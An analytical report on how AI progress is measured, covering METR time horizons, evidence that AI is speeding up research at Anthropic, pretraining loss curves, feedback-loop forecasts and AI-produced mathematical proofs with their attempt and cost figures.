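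Faisal concludes that AI is improving far more slowly at work that nobody can check automatically, but the tests don't establish that. They show that models are behind people on two such tasks, which could mean either that progress there is slow or that it started from a lower level. Suppose the horizon for some kind of judgement work is a tenth as long as the horizon for programming. If both double every 3.6 months, judgement work is only about a year behind, but if judgement improves more slowly, the gap keeps widening. Two grades a year apart show some improvement but aren't enough to work out a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the limits of AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

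Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, which weakens the checkable results too. METR has therefore extended the scale upwards without solving the problem it had with the 31 long tasks.

### Whether very long tasks exist

The meaning of a longer time horizon becomes less clear as horizons approach a working week. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A day's work is somewhat easier to divide, though its parts still affect one another. A month-long software project often goes faster with several people, and work that would take one person years nearly always consists of smaller projects.

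Few long tasks may therefore be long in the way that debugging is. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some dividing up the work and keeping the records while others did the pieces. The measured horizon would then rise sharply soon after it passed 80 hours, even though the agents had become only slightly better at any single piece.

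Cotra doubts this would work completely. People on a large project benefit from understanding how it fits together, and much of that understanding never gets written down. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the wider picture might itself be a two-month task. Still, agents are cheap to run and can do far more planning and record-keeping than a human team would tolerate. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by how many days a large team would need instead of how many hours one person would, so that a job that divides easily would not count as very difficult.

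### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Growth that looks exponential can be the first part of an S-curve, which accelerates up to an inflection point, then slows and levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that METR's data supported an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. The paper fitted an S-curve directly to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The curve's inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

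The comparison favours the S-curve. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 50% error counts the same for a four-minute horizon as for a two-hour one. Ge and colleagues measured error on the horizons themselves. On that scale, the few recent models with long horizons almost entirely determine the result, and a line that fits the logarithms well can miss by a wide margin. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves minimise different kinds of error, and that they tested their curve on the same data they used to fit it.

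The paper's S-curve also implied that horizons would level off near 200 minutes, which proved wrong almost at once. An S-curve of this type reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which the paper's curve passed around June 2025. The best horizons then were about 100 minutes, between o3's 94 in April and Grok 4's 109 in July. On the same original tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. That estimate was very uncertain, but Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared.

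Ge and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on that curve. They treat a model's ability as the product of its base ability, from pretraining, and its reasoning ability, with a separate S-curve for each. They prove that when several such curves start one after another, their product can grow exponentially for a time and then flatten after the last one. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning ability in June 2026. If this is right, exponential growth continues only as long as developers keep finding new techniques. The idea is hard to refute with later data, because any new burst of progress can be attributed to another new technique, but it gives a reason why a steady trend might end. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are.

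METR generally responds to such proposals by saying that it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. It is right that someone who has only the early part of an S-curve can't tell where it will level off, because tiny changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. But such data also can't rule out a ceiling just above the latest model, which limits METR's own extrapolations. The data are strong evidence that growth has been exponential so far, but much weaker evidence of what will happen in 2028.

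### Equal multiples are not equal steps

On METR's chart, an increase from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. Whether they are equally large gains in ability depends on how much harder tasks get as they get longer. METR's curve assumes that each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They let difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve shared by all the models, and this curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. For the models, typical task difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

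Where a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small improvement can greatly lengthen its time horizon. Suppose a model's success rate declines from 55% on two-minute tasks to 45% on half-hour tasks, crossing 50% at about 8 minutes. A slightly better model, with a success rate five percentage points higher at every task length, crosses 50% at 30 minutes. Its horizon is almost four times as long, though hardly anyone using the two models would notice a difference.

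The leading models crossed this stretch between early 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Some of the rapid growth in those years may therefore reflect small gains in ability. The 89-day doubling time, which METR calculated from models released since 2024, is particularly vulnerable to this problem. Growth above one hour is not, because difficulty rises fairly steadily from there up to the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian dispute how much of a gain in ability a given multiple of the horizon represents, but they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

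Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends the objection to all measures of AI ability, arguing that none has equal steps. Each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but each doubling of the horizon, or each point on an index, may not be the same increase in ability. The horizon has a natural unit, hours, which the Epoch index lacks. But hours measure task length, so METR's chart can't establish that ability itself grows exponentially without further argument.

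### Errors in the human times

METR fits its curve as if the human time for each task were exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

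If every task really takes twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles, but the growth rate stays the same. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that horizons have grown rapidly, even though the 27-hour estimate could be off by more than ten hours.

METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes its task times too short, because people who give up would often have needed longer than those who finish. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Timing people who are new to the software makes the task times too long, because someone who knew it would finish sooner.

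Doubling times are reliable only if the errors are about the same size for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short by ordinary standards. Recent models' horizons would then be too low, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this.

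The estimated times in the new set could cause the opposite error. If the experts guessed twice the true time for the longest tasks but were right about the short ones, a measured rise from 1 hour to 27 hours would really be a rise to 13.5 hours. That would remove one of nearly five doublings and lengthen the doubling time from four months to about five. Progress would still be fast, but forecasts for the following two years would be considerably lower.

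## Laboratory records of whether progress is speeding up

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons mostly describe released models, which can be months behind a laboratory's best. Companies' own records also cover unreleased models and the research process, including how much staff use AI and how well a model predicted text before it was made into a product. If AI has begun to speed up AI research, the effect should appear in these records first.

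However, the companies have an interest in whether progress appears to be speeding up. When Anthropic published figures on Claude's part in its research in June 2026, Tom's Hardware pointed out that they were unaudited and came days after the company filed to go public. A fast pace may impress investors but also attract regulators, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious.

Companies also make ordinary mistakes. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the survey too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence.

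### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR later examined Anthropic much more closely. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

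METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and the result depends a good deal on which models and methods are used.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with the earlier period |
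|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, before the newest unreleased ones | about 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's models, with the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The unreleased models matter more than the small change from 1.7 to 1.9 suggests. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with the Mythos class of models, and then kept rising at the old rate. The newer internal models scored too high to fit that explanation. A single jump would suggest one good idea or one larger model, while a steeper line suggests that something about the research itself has changed.

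METR offered two explanations for why the figure across all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how fast it was improving then, which would make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its scores may be the better measure of progress. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

Epoch AI found that progress on its index had already sped up in about April 2024, near the start of METR's baseline, so METR was looking for a second acceleration. If both estimates were right, Anthropic's models would now be improving roughly four times as fast as frontier models did in 2022 and 2023, although the two analyses used different indices and different sets of models.

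METR guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, then on a simple reading it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors besides AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

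#### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since a list of what makes training more efficient would be valuable to a competitor, but the removals prevent outsiders from checking how METR got from the evidence to its conclusion.

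The redactions could hide doubts about acceleration as well as support for it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite unsure how to put it together. Mowshowitz takes the report to imply that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the published one, which may be right.

The investigation had other weaknesses. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

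Still, the access revealed an estimate that Anthropic's public documents left out. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research substantially but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, which METR read, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

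The difference matters because companies tie safety measures to such thresholds. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How well models predict text

On 22 November, OpenAI published a different kind of record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so developers should track how well it predicts. He admitted that publishing the numbers would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought it more urgent to agree on shared safety measures.

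Loss measures how well a model predicts text it did not train on, and lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 10% gives 2.3. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over every fragment of the test text.

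OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means it typically gave the correct next fragment a probability of about 37%. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to about 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. They left out an unreleased model from November, which had an even lower loss of 0.732. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss can never reach zero and further reductions normally get harder, which makes the acceleration more surprising.

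Better methods could explain the faster recent progress, but OpenAI may also have started training larger models. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation instead of dates, which would help separate the two explanations. The early, flatter part of the record also reflects only the models OpenAI chose to train and release. If the company spent 2024 and 2025 making its models cheaper to run at the same level of skill, their loss would have barely changed even as its methods improved.

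The measurements may be less comparable than they look. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models have split text into fragments since GPT-4o in 2024. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made around then and exaggerate the later acceleration. It couldn't explain why loss has fallen so fast since February, long after the change. OpenAI also admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

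#### Why a sevenfold change in loss is not sevenfold progress

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds later, and OpenAI's models show how much that can be. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on newly published Anthropic data, lists the losses of several OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
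|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score on the Epoch index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Loss alone would therefore have shown little progress when reasoning models arrived. For 2026, loss may instead overstate the acceleration. METR estimated that improvement in loss sped up by a factor of 4 to 10, but found no matching acceleration on the index.

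Nobody can reliably convert a forecast of a model's loss into a forecast of its abilities. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At the 2026 pace, OpenAI's internal models would reach that range between about February and April 2027. But as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

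Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Its values are much lower than OpenAI's and can't be compared with them directly, but the curve has a similar shape. Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 across three models released between June 2024 and February 2025. It had fallen to 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November.

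From these figures, the loss of Anthropic's models fell by about 0.020 a year from March 2023 to April 2026 and by about 0.043 a year from then until November, roughly twice as fast. The chart exaggerates the change because it dates released models by their release and unreleased ones by a time when the company already had them. In August, for example, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, with a loss of 0.248, but already had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.238. If Mythos Preview existed three months before its release, the later fall took ten months instead of seven, and was about 1.5 times as fast as the earlier one instead of 2.1 times. Any estimate that adds unreleased models to a chart of releases could exaggerate acceleration in the same way.

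### Google's contrary finding

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index was still rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

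Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, sounded less cautious in an interview published on 29 November, when he described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements may both be true, since Google released several models between them, and AI could do a growing share of the work without raising the overall pace if the remaining problems were getting harder. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, so Google's record still counts against the idea that every leading laboratory has sped up as much as Anthropic.

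### The feedback argument

These records have drawn so much attention because of a possible feedback loop, in which better models do more of the work of AI research and so speed up the development of even better models. People call this loop recursive self-improvement when it runs with little human help.

There is good evidence that AI now does a lot of the labour, but the value of that labour is hard to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Code is only part of research, and programmers write more of it when it takes less effort. Even so, Kwa (2026) argued in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase implied that coding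 agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so any tendency to overrate Claude's part would inflate it. Claude's share of the progress may also be smaller than its share of the work, because the tasks people hand over first may be the least important. The forecaster Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. But the share can't grow 26-fold again, because it can't exceed 100%, and how soon it levels off depends on the hardest tasks, about which the early data are least informative.

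#### From faster researchers to faster progress

Making researchers more productive does not speed up research by the same factor. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic suggested that Mythos had made its staff about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explained that, taken literally, this meant the company would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely.

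Even a fourfold gain in staff speed would not bring results four times as fast, because experiments need chips. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six of staff work and four of waiting for experiments to run. Making the staff four times as fast cuts the total to five and a half weeks, a speed-up of 1.8 times. To double the overall pace, the staff would have to work six times as fast. Even if their work took no time, the project would still take four weeks, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.5 times unless the experiments ran faster.

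AI can shorten the experiments somewhat by helping researchers choose more informative tests, run them on smaller models, or get more out of each chip. In Anthropic's recurring test of how much a model can speed up a piece of training code, the speedup rose from about three times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The gain is presumably much smaller on code that engineers have already tuned for years. Kaplan says compute is perhaps still the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need so much of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data. If AI makes chips more productive only slowly, the supply of chips limits the whole loop of AI speeding up AI research.

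For the loop to sustain acceleration, research must also speed up by more than the problems get harder. If each new generation of models makes research 30% faster but the next generation takes 30% more work, the interval between generations stays the same. If the next generation takes 50% more work, the intervals lengthen even though AI is speeding up the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026) discusses a model of whether the feedback could be strong enough.

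One doubling at one company isn't enough to tell whether progress is speeding up, because a single boost from better tools would look much the same in its first year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The finding is significant, but the details are among the evidence Anthropic withheld, so outsiders can't tell whether METR had good reason to expect enough chips or simply saw no shortage yet.

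#### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree widely about what happens next. In February 2026, Kwa published a simple model in which AI research becomes 99% automated in about 2032, about five years later than in Todd's extrapolation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. On 13 November, he announced that he had changed his mind, and he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

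In a debate two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%.

AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for Patel's new forecast, which therefore assumes that AI will make similar progress in AI research. But a mathematician can easily test a proof with a proof checker, whereas an idea for training a better model may take weeks on thousands of chips to test. The more AI research can be done on paper or in small experiments, the stronger Patel's case. If most of it needs large training runs, even a model that reasons as well as the best researchers would spend much of its time waiting for results, and a date closer to Erdil's would be more plausible.

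## New results that AI systems have produced

Patel's forecast changed because AI models had begun to solve mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades. A proof of an old conjecture shows that a model can produce one, but not how often models succeed or at what cost. A laboratory that tries 4,000 open problems, with a 0.1% chance of solving each, will solve about four on average and has a 98% chance of solving at least one. If it announces only its successes, outsiders can't distinguish it from a laboratory that tried four problems and solved them all.

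### Three counterexamples

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more, n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true for the best possible arrangement.

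In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangements of n points have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 is only about 25 for 10^100 points, but it keeps growing with n and is about 630 for 10^200 points.

The rescaled grid is related to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more unit distances, and used advanced number theory to prove that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter for points in a plane. Nine outside mathematicians checked the argument, and Alon, Bloom and colleagues published a shorter version. Daniel Litt, one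 of these mathematicians, wrote that it was the first result an AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is a constant other than zero, another polynomial map can undo the original. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the map from (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a nonzero determinant guarantees only that a map can be undone near each point.

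On 20 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found using Claude. His entire announcement was a casual social media post, which Monash Lens quotes in the title *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged extends the counterexample to every higher dimension.

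A counterexample needs only a constant determinant and two different points that the map sends to the same place. A computer can confirm both almost instantly. Tao considered it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found the map. On the day of the announcement, other people checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it in a separate system, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

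The third counterexample settles the invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space has an eigenvector, a direction that the transformation only rescales. The line along that direction is an invariant subspace, because the transformation never moves a point off it. Such subspaces let mathematicians break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces.

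A Hilbert space of infinite dimension extends ordinary space to infinitely many dimensions while keeping lengths and angles. For decades, nobody knew whether every bounded linear operator on such a space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with Claude as its author, that constructs an operator without one.

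Mathematicians already had counterexamples for some Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles. The invariant subspace problem concerns Hilbert spaces, so a formal proof about the wrong kind of space could have passed every computer check without settling it. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the group Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof, ran it through three separate checkers and confirmed that it was about Hilbert spaces.

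### Two proofs

VP ≠ VNP is a general claim about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need, so a single example could refute it but not prove it. To compute the determinant of a square table, one picks a number from each row without using any column twice, multiplies the numbers, and adds up the products for every possible way of picking, half of them with a minus sign. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, calculates that the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9 has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

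Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture about four hours apart on 23 November, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant made the conjecture in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from the entries of a matrix. The work needed to compute the determinant grows only like a fixed power of n, the number of rows, and Valiant conjectured that no method for computing the permanent is that fast.

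Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c. That equals n raised to the power c × (log n)^(1/3). Because this exponent grows with n, the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰⁰. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes roughly 2^n operations, far more than either bound. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson gives these figures in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) and thought the two proofs used similar techniques.

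Neither proof settles P ≠ NP, the more famous conjecture that some problems are quick to check but not quick to solve. Ordinary computers can manipulate individual bits, which may give them shortcuts that are unavailable with only addition and multiplication, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP rose only from 95% to 96%. In June, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) had discussed whether an AI proof of P ≠ NP was near. In November, his post *VP ≠ VNP* called the new result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

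The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628, which is 130 too many. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If they do, the formula's error always stays small, and for a million it must be below 550.

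On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he began the search in an easier setting, then steered it towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He said a crucial suggestion near the end came from Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the Lean language and its main mathematics library, endorsed the proof.

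In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The success three months later suggests rapid improvement, although Alpöge may have guided the later search more closely or used more compute.

#### Correct proofs that people struggle to read

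Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions and earlier results. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people must still confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove. A proof can also pass this check without anyone understanding it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

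In October, OpenAI produced a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help.

The unit distance proof was easier to learn from. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians who checked it, asked whether it had improved anyone's understanding of the problem and answered "a moderated yes", because it showed that number theory could help with such questions much more than anyone had suspected. How much a result helps mathematicians may therefore depend on how much of the argument people can absorb, and these models have increased the supply of proofs faster than they have helped people absorb them.

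### Proofs about software

The same kind of checking works for programs. Formal verification proves that a property holds for all the inputs the proof covers, whereas testing only runs the program on some inputs. Formal verification used to take so much work that few projects attempted it. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

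Dividing 20 person-years by the time Claude took would exaggerate the gain, because the seL4 project proved that the kernel's code does what its full specification requires, while the RISC-V proof rules out one kind of error under stated conditions. A library can be free of memory errors and still return wrong answers, but attackers commonly use memory errors to break into software. Proofs for 123 libraries also show that the method works repeatedly, whereas a single proof could have reflected a lucky choice of program. The success rate can't be calculated without the number of libraries on which the method failed.

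### A disputed enzyme system

Biologists edit genes with a tool adapted from CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called this "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts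 and that its biology team could not see them.

Both accounts could be true, since two groups searching similar databases for similar patterns may well find the same system. Anthropic's reply addresses whether the Copenhagen team's work leaked, but not how much Anthropic's staff steered the agents. A full record of the staff's instructions would help settle that. If staff had pointed the agents towards a particular family of enzymes, the result would still show that agents can search databases on a large scale, but it would be weaker evidence that agents can decide what is worth looking for.

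The system's function was also still unknown in early October. A database search can show that an unusual group of genes exists, but finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory experiments.

Mathematics has had disputes over originality too, because a proof checker can't detect whether an idea is new. Vidmar (2026) reports in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* that OpenAI published ten solutions to open problems in August, and that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments in the papers, which had not cited them.

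### Attempts, failures and cost

Laboratories have published such figures for only some of their results. The best are from October, when OpenAI released results on 372 math problems. Its model had tried about 4,000, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026).

| Effort | Problems tried | Results | Published computation or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
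| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 | 23 small improvements, 36 ties with the best known result | Not given |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Not given (a rumour says about 500) | 10 | About $2,000 |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Several famous problems | 1 | "Millions of dollars" |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372, many of them partial | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |

The AlphaEvolve figures come from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). One of the mathematicians who used the system said an expert might have made any one of the improvements in a few months, so AlphaEvolve was useful mainly because it covered so many problems.

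Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined OpenAI's October release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI described about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) as fully solved, which is 6% of those the model had tried. Another 27% were special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

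Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost about as much, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. That is about 17 times the cost of a successful run, but still much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

The August figure has the same problem. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions. If the $2,000 covered only the successes and each failure cost as much as a success, the total would have been about $100,000. The rumour and these assumptions could be wrong, but the estimate shows why a reported cost is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

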